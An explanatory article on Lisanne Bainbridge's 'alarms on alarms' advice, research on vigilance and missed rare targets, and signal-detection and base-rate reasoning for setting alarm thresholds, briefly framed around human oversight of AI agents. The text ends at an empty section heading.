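# Alerts for rare failures: Bainbridge's advice to human monitors and its use in overseeing AI systems

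## What Bainbridge recommended and why

An alert is a signal meant to draw attention to a possible problem. An alarm, the usual word in control rooms and hospitals, is an alert that calls for a timely response. Some failures seldom occur but need someone to deal with them when they do, such as a stuck valve in a chemical plant, a stopped heart on a hospital ward, or an AI system doing something nobody authorised. Designers rely on alerts for these failures because people are poor at watching for events that almost never happen. But a detector can miss the failure or sound when nothing is wrong. The signal can reach an operator too late or among a hundred others, and an alarm system can break down without anyone noticing.

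In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that an operator who must notice an unlikely event quickly needs artificial assistance, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". Much of the later discussion starts from this advice. In a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch found 1,800 works citing Bainbridge's paper on Google Scholar in November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper on flight-deck automation, which covers some of the same ground. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends her reasoning to people who oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It argues that automation leaves these overseers least prepared for the rare events where their oversight matters most.

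### Two tasks left to people

Bainbridge, who worked at University College London, presented the first version of her paper at a conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982. *Automatica*, a control-engineering journal, published the paper the next year as a five-page "Brief Paper". She wrote mainly about process industries, where a plant makes its product continuously or in batches, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits. In such a plant, a computer might handle normal running and shut-down while people handled start-up and anything abnormal.

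Strauch places the paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station, when managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators to eliminate human error. Bainbridge thought this would backfire, because designers make errors too and operators must still do the tasks that designers cannot work out how to automate. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect.

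The operator of an automated plant is left with two tasks. The operator monitors whether the automatic system is working correctly and, when it is not, calls someone more experienced or takes over.

Taking over from an automated system is difficult. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may now be inexperienced. Such an operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled processes by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm has no time to do this and must act on minimal information. Frequent alarms would at least provide practice, but the most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to step in. Bainbridge concluded that these systems may therefore need the greatest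 investment in operator training, which she called perhaps the final irony.

### Why an alarm must do the watching

Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automatic system is harder than it looks, even for an operator who only has to call a supervisor if something goes wrong. Her first reason, drawn from work that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1950, was that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. If that is right, nobody can do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely abnormalities, and an automatic alarm system connected to sound signals has to do it. Controlling the plant by hand would only partly solve the problem. Manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at as part of the job, but she thought they might do no better than anyone else on the rest.

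The alarm system can itself break, and somebody has to notice when it does. Bainbridge did not expect the operator to notice if the equipment had worked acceptably for a long time, because a working alarm system is another source of information that rarely changes. One classic remedy was to make operators keep a written log of the readings, but she objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

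The irony Bainbridge called more serious is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, count this among her three main ironies, and recall her point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or looking for. The problem is mainly knowledge, not attention, because operators must know what correct behaviour is before they can spot a departure from it. In batch production, where temperatures and other variables have to follow a particular course over time, knowing this takes special training or displays.

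Operators also cannot check in real time that a computer with fully specified rules is following them, because it decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, using more exact criteria. They can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the work, operators have no sound basis for overruling it, which is why Bainbridge called their task impossible.

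That conclusion would hold even if the half-hour limit turned out to be wrong, because a perfectly alert operator would face the same difficulty. An alarm can bring a drowsy operator's attention back to a temperature that has left its permitted range, but it doesn't help the operator judge whether the computer chose the right temperature.

### What an alarm decides

When a designer has a machine do the monitoring, the machine also determines when to raise an alarm, and it can be wrong in two ways. A household smoke detector, for example, measures particles in the air and sounds when the reading passes a set level, called its threshold. If it sounds during a fire, that is a hit; if it stays silent during a fire, that is a miss; and if it sounds because someone burnt the toast, that is a false alarm.

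Suppose a household records fires and smoke detector alarms over 1,000 evenings. Fires break out on 2 of them, and the detector sounds both times. It also sounds on 50 of the 998 evenings without a fire, when somebody is frying. The base rate, the share of evenings with a fire, is 2 in 1,000. The hit rate, the share of fires that set off the detector, is 100 percent. The false alarm rate, the share of fire-free evenings on which the detector sounds, is about 5 percent. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which here is 50 out of 52.

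Raising the threshold would spare the household some of the 50 alarms but increase the risk of missing a fire. Bainbridge (1998), in *Processes underlying human performance*, a chapter for an aviation handbook, explained this trade-off using a radar screen. The weakest echoes have never come from aircraft and the strongest always have, but those in between can come from aircraft or other objects, and no rule classifies all of them correctly. For this reason, she noted, specialists do not call misses and false alarms "errors". Operators can only choose how strong an echo must be before they report it. In an early-warning station, where a miss could be a disaster, it may be sensible to set that level low and accept more false alarms. Operators who dislike the work that follows each detection may gradually raise it and report fewer. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires better evidence,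 such as a detector that separates smoke from steam.

A person must then decide what the alarm means. In the same chapter, Bainbridge imagined a pilot who sees the "engine oil low" light come on. Either the engine or the instrument may be faulty. The pilot judges which is more likely from past experience with this aircraft and others, or looks for more evidence, before considering what to do about the flight. The instrument and the pilot therefore act as two detectors in series, and how readily the pilot believes the light depends partly on how reliable it has been in the past.

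### "Alarms on alarms"

In the second part of her 1983 paper, Bainbridge offered remedies as suggestions for discussion. She wrote that the right choice for a plant would depend on such things as its size, how fast the process changes, how often the control fails and how cheaply the plant can shut down. She opened section 2.1, on monitoring, more firmly, writing that the operator "must" have artificial assistance wherever a low-probability event has to be noticed quickly. The advice applies only when an event is both rare and urgent, so it doesn't cover a slow leak that an inspector will find on the next round, however rare such leaks are.

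She also argued that an operator cannot get quickly to the correct part of a large plant without alarms, because the process has so many control loops. Each loop is a sensor, a controller and something like a valve that together hold one quantity steady. Preferably, she added, the operator should also have some form of "alarm analysis". She warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help, and referred readers to a 1981 volume edited by Rasmussen and Rouse for the problems of designing large alarm systems. Her later chapter partly explains why too many alarms confuse. Very conspicuous signals, she wrote, override the way people usually direct their attention, which makes them useful as warnings but a nuisance when they are irrelevant, because they interrupt thinking about the main task.

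The rest of section 2.1 covers other aids, most of which have problems. A screen could show the operator the target values for each stage of a batch. But the operator will not watch the screen if the computer rarely fails, and a computer that can work out the right values should also be able to monitor the process and raise alarms. Others had often suggested giving bored monitors more to detect by artificially increasing the number of signals. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. Checking a computer also takes effort. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Bainbridge also briefly discussed faults that automatic control hides by compensating for them.

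Nowhere did she define "alarms on alarms", and the phrase can bear two meanings.

It may mean an alarm that summarises other alarms. The sentence directly after it, about alarm analysis, supports this reading, because that term had a fairly settled meaning at the time. *The Propagation of Faults in Process Plants*, a review by Andow, Lees and Murphy from about 1980, describes the problem that alarm analysis addressed. One fault on a large plant can set off many alarms, and the operator then has to sort them into related groups and find the basic fault behind each group. In alarm analysis, a computer helps with the sorting. Engineers draw up a network of how the plant's alarms affect one another, and when alarms come in, the computer uses the network to arrange them in a tree that traces the fault as it spreads. If a pump stops, for instance, the operator could see the low flow and the rising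 temperature as consequences of one event. The British nuclear stations at Oldbury and Wylfa had such systems, but Andow and colleagues knew of only one or two experiments elsewhere in the process industries.

The phrase may instead mean an alarm that monitors the alarm system. Earlier in the paper, Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system is not working. She ruled out the operator and left the question open. Such an alarm would be an answer. A blog summary of her paper, also titled *Ironies of automation*, interprets the phrase this way and puts it directly after the question. Strauch wrote only that she suggested "enhanced alarms and displays", which fits either meaning.

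Her text does not settle the matter, and the two devices help with different problems. Suppose that the temperature sensor on a reactor sticks at a normal value. No alarm sounds, so an alarm that summarises other alarms stays silent too. A device that tests the sensor could find the fault. Now suppose that one failed pump sets off fifty alarms. A summary would help the operator more than a test confirming that all fifty alarms work. A large plant may well need both devices. The testing device also raises Bainbridge's own question again, because someone has to notice when it fails. She did not say where this series of checks should stop.

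### What she argued and what others measured

Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own in the 1983 paper. She relied on other people's studies, usually describing each in a sentence or two, and two of the thirty entries in her reference list are her own earlier work. The evidence for her claims is uneven. Laboratory research supports the half-hour limit on attention, but she cited nothing for the claim that operators stop checking equipment that has long worked well, or for the remark about logs. Ephrath's result came from a symposium talk. Bainbridge wrote that people who had collected figures on operating problems caused by designers' errors were reluctant to publish them. The claim that a person cannot check a faster computer in real time rests on reasoning about what the computer is for, so a reader can assess it without data.

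*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reports the same ironies about three decades after Bainbridge's paper, and new ones in cloud computing, where cheap computing resources can lead to less dependable systems when developers bypass company procedures. According to the abstract, relying on published or reported cases makes it hard to tell how widespread the problems are.

The recommendation depends most on Bainbridge's claim about attention, which she stated more strongly at some times than at others. In 1983 she called monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible". In the 1998 chapter she wrote only that people find it difficult to keep directing their attention to very unlikely signals. She may not have meant to weaken the claim, since the chapter mentions the subject in passing. The wording still matters, because an automatic alarm is the only option if the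 task is impossible. If it is only difficult, a plant's owner could reasonably compare the alarm, with its false alarms and upkeep, against shorter watches or a second person on watch. That comparison would depend on how many rare events people miss and how soon in a watch they begin to miss them.

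## Why people miss rare events

Research on how soon watchers begin to miss things started with wartime radar observers on British aircraft over the Bay of Biscay, who looked for the faint blips that showed German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on the work of tank crews, describes how these observers missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were extensively trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. The half-hour limit in Bainbridge's paper comes from the experiments he reported in 1948 and 1950.

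### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's observers watched a six-inch pointer travel around a plain white dial. It moved the same small distance every second but occasionally jumped twice as far, and the observers had to report each double jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Double jumps were therefore one in 100 movements by Shalev's figure and about one in 150 by io9's.

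Over a two-hour watch, the observers caught about 84 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74 percent in the second, 73 percent in the third and 72 percent in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall in detection over a session the vigilance decrement. The share of signals missed rose from about 16 to 28 percent, which is a serious loss for an aircrew hunting submarines. But the observers still caught most signals at the end of the watch, so Shalev's statement that performance declined "drastically" seems too strong.

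Mackworth also found that observers' performance recovered fully when they took a half-hour break after a half-hour watch. Another group waited for telephone instructions while watching the clock, which made them worse overall. Their detection rose sharply, though, when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a "danger zone", where they should expect more signals, but this warning made no difference.

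### Half an hour, and "humanly impossible"

Forty years after Bainbridge's paper, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) repeated her half-hour limit on attention in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, where they asked whether people will notice when they need to step in on an AI system. They described paying attention for longer than that as difficult rather than impossible.

The half-hour figure comes partly from how experimenters counted detections. If they use half-hour blocks, a decline that begins after ten minutes looks much like one that begins after thirty. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, complained that blocks of 10 to 30 minutes hide the part of the curve that changes fastest. His later analysis, cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, found that the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into a watch and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. Half an hour is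 therefore closer to the end of the decline than to its start.

The size of the decline varies between tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that all used about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85 to 75 percent, much as in Mackworth's test. In the other two, it fell from roughly 67 and 72 percent to slightly above 50. Teichner pooled 37 studies and found that the loss was small when the signal stood still and larger when the observer had to follow something moving, which he attributed to tired eyes. None of the studies, including those he pooled, met his original standards, partly because experimenters gave people too little practice and rarely established how well they could detect the signal when fresh.

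*Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) challenges "humanly impossible" more directly. Adams thought that Mackworth's task, with its single source and brief signals, was a poor model of newer control systems. His volunteers watched a simulated air-defence screen for three hours. It showed six aircraft symbols, each carrying the letter G, and occasionally one G changed to an F for 20 seconds. This happened about once a minute in one condition and about once every five minutes in another. The volunteers detected nearly all of these changes in every condition he tried. They responded more slowly as the session went on, but he judged that this would matter little in practice for most systems.

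The difference is probably that Adams's signals stayed on the screen for 20 seconds, so an observer who looked away could still catch them, whereas looking away from Mackworth's clock at the wrong moment meant missing the double jump. Many industrial faults also persist. A temperature that has drifted out of range, for example, usually stays there until someone acts. For such faults, people can do what Bainbridge called impossible. But her advice concerned events that someone must notice quickly, and for those, the slower responses that Adams recorded are a reason not to rely on a human monitor.

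These signals were all frequent compared with serious faults in a chemical plant, which may be months apart. Even the slower of Adams's conditions produced about 36 signals in a session. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection becomes less accurate as signals become less frequent, so the laboratory figures are more likely to overstate than understate how well a plant operator would detect faults.

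In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a case closer to Bainbridge's, asking whether people notice a single failure of an automated system. *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an unsigned online summary of their paper and two others, describes the experiment. Participants in a flight simulation monitored an automatic system that handled the engine readings. Those who also had to steer and manage fuel were worse at detecting the failure than people who controlled the engine function by hand. More of these busier participants caught it in the first 10 minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last 10. Participants who only monitored the engine system caught it equally well early and late. The results support Bainbridge's worry about people who supervise automation, but suggest that competing work, as well as boredom, takes their attention away.

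### Why detection falls

Psychologists have proposed several causes for the vigilance decrement. One is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. If so, observers should do worse when they have more events to inspect, even if the number of real signals stays the same. In a 1964 experiment by Jerison and Pickett, which Reece (1973) describes in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, observers caught about 90 percent of 15 signals among a slow stream of ordinary events, but only 30 percent of 15 in a faster stream. Reece points out that each event in the faster stream was also less likely to be a signal, so either difference could explain the result. Later experimenters held that likelihood constant and still found that observers did worse with a faster stream.

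Another explanation is that watching is so dull that observers grow drowsy or think about something else. Adams tested a version of this by giving some of his volunteers a small decision about each changed symbol, such as whether its number was odd or even. Making the decision reduced the decline, as expected if the observers needed stimulation. Mackworth's rest breaks and telephone message fit both explanations, because a break could restore depleted attention or relieve monotony.

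Observers may also see the signals as well as before but become less willing to report them. This is the threshold from the smoke-detector example, now inside a person. Practice sessions often contain many signals, and once the real watch begins, observers learn that signals are scarcer than they thought and start to demand stronger evidence. To separate willingness from eyesight, researchers use two measures from signal detection theory. The first, sensitivity, is

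d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The second, the response criterion, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

which rises as the observer becomes more reluctant to report.

Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 84 to 74 percent, as in Mackworth's test, and the false alarm rate falls from 2 to 1 percent. Sensitivity barely changes, from 3.05 to 2.97, but the criterion rises from 0.53 to 0.84, which means the observer has become more cautious about reporting a signal. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 2 percent, sensitivity would have fallen to 2.70, and the same drop in hits would look largely like a loss of perception. The two cases differ by only one false alarm per 100 ordinary events.

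Researchers disagreed from the start about why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, meaning that observers needed more evidence before reporting a signal. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who had observers watch a clock hand for occasional pauses, instead found a fall in sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events. *Vigilance and Target Detection* mostly favors the criterion explanation and limits true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events. Teichner refused to use either measure because observers in most vigilance studies make so few false alarms.

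Attention may also lapse for short periods. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. If the observer in the example kept the same sensitivity and criterion while watching but daydreamed 12 percent of the time, the hit rate would fall to about 74 percent and the false alarm rate to about 1.8 percent. The formulas would then wrongly show a drop in sensitivity, to 2.75, and a stricter criterion. *The vigilance decrement* gives this possibility as one reason to doubt the older reports of falling sensitivity.

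In *Psychometric curves reveal three mechanisms of vigilance decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) found a way to tell the causes apart. They varied the strength of signals and plotted how often people reported a signal at each strength. The curve rises from weak signals, which people rarely report, to strong ones, which they nearly always report. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. Poorer sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top end, because inattentive people miss even obvious signals. When McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a session for 99 young adults, they found evidence of all three changes. Their method does not show whether overwork or boredom causes the lapses.

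The remedy depends on why people miss signals. Rest breaks, a second watcher, or a signal that stays visible until somebody responds should help with lapses. A cautious observer needs some reason to expect signals. A faint signal has to become clearer. Reece found that people who could tell the signal from the background 90 percent of the time in a separate test showed no decrement, while those at 75 percent declined sharply. People also generally detect signals more often and more steadily by ear than by eye, which supports Bainbridge's advice to connect alarms to sound.

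### Rarity without a long watch

Shorter watches would not solve the whole problem, because people miss rare things even when they have only just started looking. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images, somewhat as an airport screener looks for a weapon in a bag. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the images did.

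Researchers on visual search call the base rate "prevalence", and they call the tendency to miss rare targets the "prevalence effect". It depends on how often the searcher finds something, so a rested person will still tend to miss rare targets, whereas a half-hour rest can reverse the vigilance decrement, which depends on time spent watching. The prevalence effect occurs even when the image stays in view and the searcher decides when to stop looking. Wolfe and colleagues found that people who seldom found a target stopped searching an image sooner, sometimes in less time than they usually needed to find a target that was there.

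In a 1969 vigilance study, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays containing a target from 2 to 36 percent. *The vigilance decrement* reports that both hits and false alarms rose as targets became more common, as one would expect if people report targets more readily when they are more common. This adjustment is reasonable for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, because "nothing there" is nearly always the correct answer when targets are rare, but it is a poor policy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

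In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned whether people in these experiments had really failed to see the targets. They argued that people who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row get into a rhythm and press the key before they have finished deciding. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. On this account, the laboratory effect came largely from pressing the key too soon, and would matter less wherever a person has time to reconsider.

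Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They repeated the test with harder images resembling X-rayed luggage, and the chance to correct did not remove the effect. Both results can be right. A person who has just answered "no" may realise at once that they missed an easily seen target, but someone who stopped a careful search too soon has not seen the target and so doesn't know to correct the answer.

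Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists there missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 percent. The readers in the second setting also knew they were in a study, so the base rate wasn't the only difference. Even so, the result makes it difficult to dismiss the effect of rarity as hasty key presses by student volunteers.

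### Adding artificial events

If people miss targets because they rarely find any, an obvious remedy is to give them more to find. Reece tested this in a visual watching task by adding artificial signals and making them more frequent as the session went on, while the rate of real signals stayed the same. The observers' criterion held steady and the decline disappeared. The effect may also last. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better than those who trained with rare ones, however often signals appeared in the test.

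Airports routinely use this remedy, in the form of threat image projection. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the method. Software occasionally inserts an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the scan of a real bag. The screener doesn't know which scans have been altered and must respond within a set time, as for a real threat. If the screener reports a threat, a message shows whether it was artificial, and if it wasn't, the screener treats the bag as suspicious. A message also appears if the screener misses an artificial threat.

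The system therefore gives screeners extra targets, along with feedback they hardly ever get in real work, where a screener who misses a knife will probably never find out. The airport also gets a record of misses, though Hofer and Schwaninger advised pooling a large amount of data before judging any individual. They also recommended using a large library of images that represents the objects screeners must find, and allowing for each image's difficulty. Otherwise, a screener might look worse than a colleague only because the software chose harder images.

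The evidence that artificial targets improve detection comes mainly from experiments that showed people many targets in a short period. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to make people more willing to report a target, and most failed. The method that worked was a short burst of searching in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. They remained more willing to report targets for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

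In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained American airport security officers. The officers searched three blocks of simulated bags in which at most 5 percent held a threat, then a block with feedback in which half did, and then another block with few threats. They found a larger share of the threats in the last block than in the first three. They had also become more willing to report a threat, so an airport that used this method could expect to open more harmless bags. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement, since the officers had already searched four blocks by then.

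Unlike the bursts, threat image projection spreads its targets thinly through a shift. An airport that put an artificial threat in one bag in 50 would raise the prevalence only to about 2 percent, and the 2007 experiments found high miss rates at that level too. The feedback might still help, but we can't assume that scattered images bring the same benefit as the bursts.

Bainbridge's warning against making the computer fail more often does not apply to threat image projection, because a projected gun is a test of the screener rather than a fault in the X-ray machine. The machine identifies the gun as a test within moments, so the screener has no reason to think the equipment is unreliable. The effect of false alarms on trust is a separate matter, because false alarms are real mistakes by the detector. Bainbridge did not object to artificial events in general, since in the same paper she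 recommended simulators for giving operators experience of low-probability events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not.

When an airport screener stops the belt for a test image of a gun, the airport loses a few seconds. But a control-room operator who believes that a cooling pump has failed may begin to shut down a plant, so the operator would have to be told that the failure was a test before the response reached the equipment.

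## Setting the threshold when failures are rare

A screener who seldom finds a weapon starts to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. A machine's threshold stays where someone set it, but that person must still trade off missed failures against false alarms, and the choice gets harder as failures get rarer.

### Two overlapping distributions

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate an observer's sensitivity from their willingness to report, and it works equally well for machines. Suppose a company checks each of its many pumps once a day with a vibration sensor. Healthy pumps vary in how much they vibrate, and their readings form a bell curve around a typical value. Pumps that are about to fail vibrate more on average, so their readings form a second bell curve to the right of the first. Readings where the curves overlap are ambiguous, like the middling echoes on Bainbridge's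 radar screen.

The share of the healthy curve above the sensor's threshold is the false alarm rate, and the share of the failing curve above it is the hit rate. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′. A better sensor, or one mounted closer to the bearing, moves the curves apart and increases d′. Moving the threshold changes both rates in the same direction but does not change d′.

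### Why most alerts about a rare failure are false

Suppose 1 check in 100,000 is of a pump about to fail, and the sensor has a hit rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. In a million checks, ten pumps are about to fail, and the sensor flags 9.5 of them on average. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 healthy pumps. The predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real failure, is 9.5 out of roughly 10,010, or just under 0.1 percent.

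The general formula follows from the same count. If p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then hits make up a fraction pH of all checks and false alarms a fraction (1 − p)F. Therefore

predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause given that its effect has been observed. When the failure rate p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so false alarms outnumber hits unless the false-alarm rate F is about as small as p.

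The alert still carries a lot of information. Beforehand, the odds that a given pump was failing were 1 to 99,999. The alert multiplies those odds by H/F, which is 95, so the pump is nearly a hundred times as likely to be failing as before, though the chance is still small.

The sensor's silence is almost always correct, with only about one silent check in two million missing a failing pump, but this is mostly because failures are rare. If the company removed the sensor and assumed that every pump was healthy, it would still be right 99.999 percent of the time. The overall share of correct answers is therefore a poor measure of a detector for rare failures.

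Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to cars. Collisions are so uncommon in ordinary driving that only a small proportion of warnings would concern a real one, even though some alarm systems combined high hit rates with low false alarm rates. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley argued that designers often ignore the base rate when they balance false alarms against misses, and that the resulting false alarms commonly lead people to neglect the equipment.

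Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) examined this problem in software that searches computer records for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring the base rate when judging a probability. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of having it.

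He then imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Its computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur daily, and each affects about ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day and a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If the software caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer would see about two real alarms and one false alarm each day, a predictive value of 66 percent. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, false alarms would rise to a hundred a day and the predictive value drop to about 2 percent.

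Lowering the hit rate from 100 to 70 percent has a much smaller effect, reducing the predictive value only from 66 to 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor, which is true of how far the officer can believe an alarm. But the hit rate still matters, because at 70 percent the site would miss about four intrusions a week.

Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests. Several systems had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, even though he used the most favorable figure wherever a test gave a range. A few others came close to the requirement, but he left open whether they would do as well on real networks.

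Some of the software he discussed has no adjustable score. It looks for signatures, which are patterns known from earlier attacks, and the breadth of a signature serves as the threshold. A broad signature catches more variations of an attack but also flags more harmless traffic. Axelsson gave the example of calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also Rudolph the reindeer.

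*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules at a security centre, found the same trade-off. Rules significantly increased analysts' workload if they matched a general characteristic of malicious behaviour, which people believe improves coverage, or if they failed to distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. Better-designed rules could reduce the centre's workload while maintaining coverage. In signal detection terms, a rule that checks whether an attack succeeded improves the detector's sensitivity, whereas a narrower rule may only move the threshold.

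### Raising the threshold

The pump company might decide that it wants no more than about ten false alerts in a million checks. It then needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. To work out how many failures the sensor would still catch, assume that both bell curves are normal distributions with the same spread. The original rates then fix the sensitivity:

d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.01) = 1.645 + 2.326 = 3.97.

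Since d′ stays the same when the threshold moves, the new hit rate must satisfy

z(H) = 3.97 + z(0.00001) = 3.97 − 4.26 = −0.29,

which makes H about 38 percent. The sensor now raises 10 false alerts in a million checks instead of 10,000, and its predictive value climbs to 28 percent. But it misses six failures in ten, and most of its alerts are still false. To combine the stricter false alarm rate with the original hit rate of 95 percent, the company would need a sensor with a d′ of about 5.9.

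The 38 percent depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curves. If readings from failing pumps were one and a half times as spread out as those from healthy pumps, and the sensor had the same rates of 95 and 1 percent at its original threshold, the stricter threshold would catch about 64 percent of failures. To know which figure is right, the company would need a very large number of readings from healthy pumps, because it would have to measure how often they produce extreme readings that occur only about once in 100,000. Axelsson considered it an open question how far the general results of detection theory apply to intrusion detection.

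### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Whether the stricter threshold is an improvement depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. An alert about a healthy pump wastes a technician's visit. Silence about a failing pump costs whatever damage the visit would have prevented. For any single reading, an alert is the cheaper choice when

(chance of failure) × (cost of a miss) > (chance of no failure) × (cost of a false alarm).

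By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure after a reading are the earlier odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the number of times more often failing pumps produce that reading than healthy pumps do. Substituting it and rearranging gives the rule for setting the threshold: alert when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the term (1 − p)/p is about 100,000. If a miss cost the same as a false alarm, an alert would be justified only when a reading was at least 100,000 times as common among failing pumps as among healthy ones. If a miss cost 100,000 times as much, the company should send a technician whenever a reading is more common among failing pumps than among healthy ones.

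The following table applies the rule to the pump sensor, using the equal normal curves. The last column shows how many times as bad as a false alarm a miss must be for each threshold to be the best one.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Failures caught per million checks | False alerts per million checks | Predictive value | Best if a miss costs this many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.5% | 9.9 | 80,000 | 0.012% | 1,000,000 |
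| 1% | 95% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.095% | 26,000 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 6.0 | 100 | 5.7% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 38% | 3.8 | 10 | 28% | 12 |

If a visit costs $50 and a missed failure causes a $50 million fire, a miss costs a million times as much as a false alarm, and the company should choose the most lenient threshold in the table. Compared with the original setting, the company pays $3.5 million for 70,000 more visits per million checks, but it catches 0.45 more failures on average, which saves about $22 million. This is the right choice even though technicians visit some 8,000 healthy pumps for every failing one, so a low predictive value does not show that a threshold is badly set.

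However, the formula assigns the same $50 cost to the eighty-thousandth useless visit as to the first. Technicians who have found nothing wrong on thousands of visits may start to arrive late or not go at all, and then an alert no longer prevents the fire. A false alarm can therefore cost more than the $50 for the visit, because it also makes the response to later alerts less certain.

Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, ran into this difficulty with a system that warns bus drivers about pedestrians. They made up figures for 100 miles of driving with ten real threats. The chance of hitting a pedestrian was 0.1 percent after a correct warning, 10 percent after a miss and 1 percent after a false alarm, and each collision cost $2 million. A strict threshold, with two misses and two false alarms, had an expected cost of $456,000. A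 more lenient one, with one miss and three false alarms, reduced this to $278,000. A very lenient threshold almost eliminated misses but produced 20 false alarms, which raised the expected cost to $439,800.

Nadler and colleagues noted that finding the best threshold would be easy if those chances stayed fixed, but they expected drivers to respond differently as the mix of warnings changed. For example, if 20 false alarms per 100 miles led drivers to ignore the system completely, a correct warning would be no better than a miss, and the expected cost at the lenient threshold would be about $2 million, the same as having no warning system.

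A designer therefore has to set the threshold for the machine and the person together. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with an automatic detector outperformed a person alone only when the detector's false alarm rate was fairly low. The pump company could still justify the lenient threshold, but it would have to ensure that technicians carried out the visits and include the expense of ensuring this in the cost of a false alarm.

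### Adding a second check

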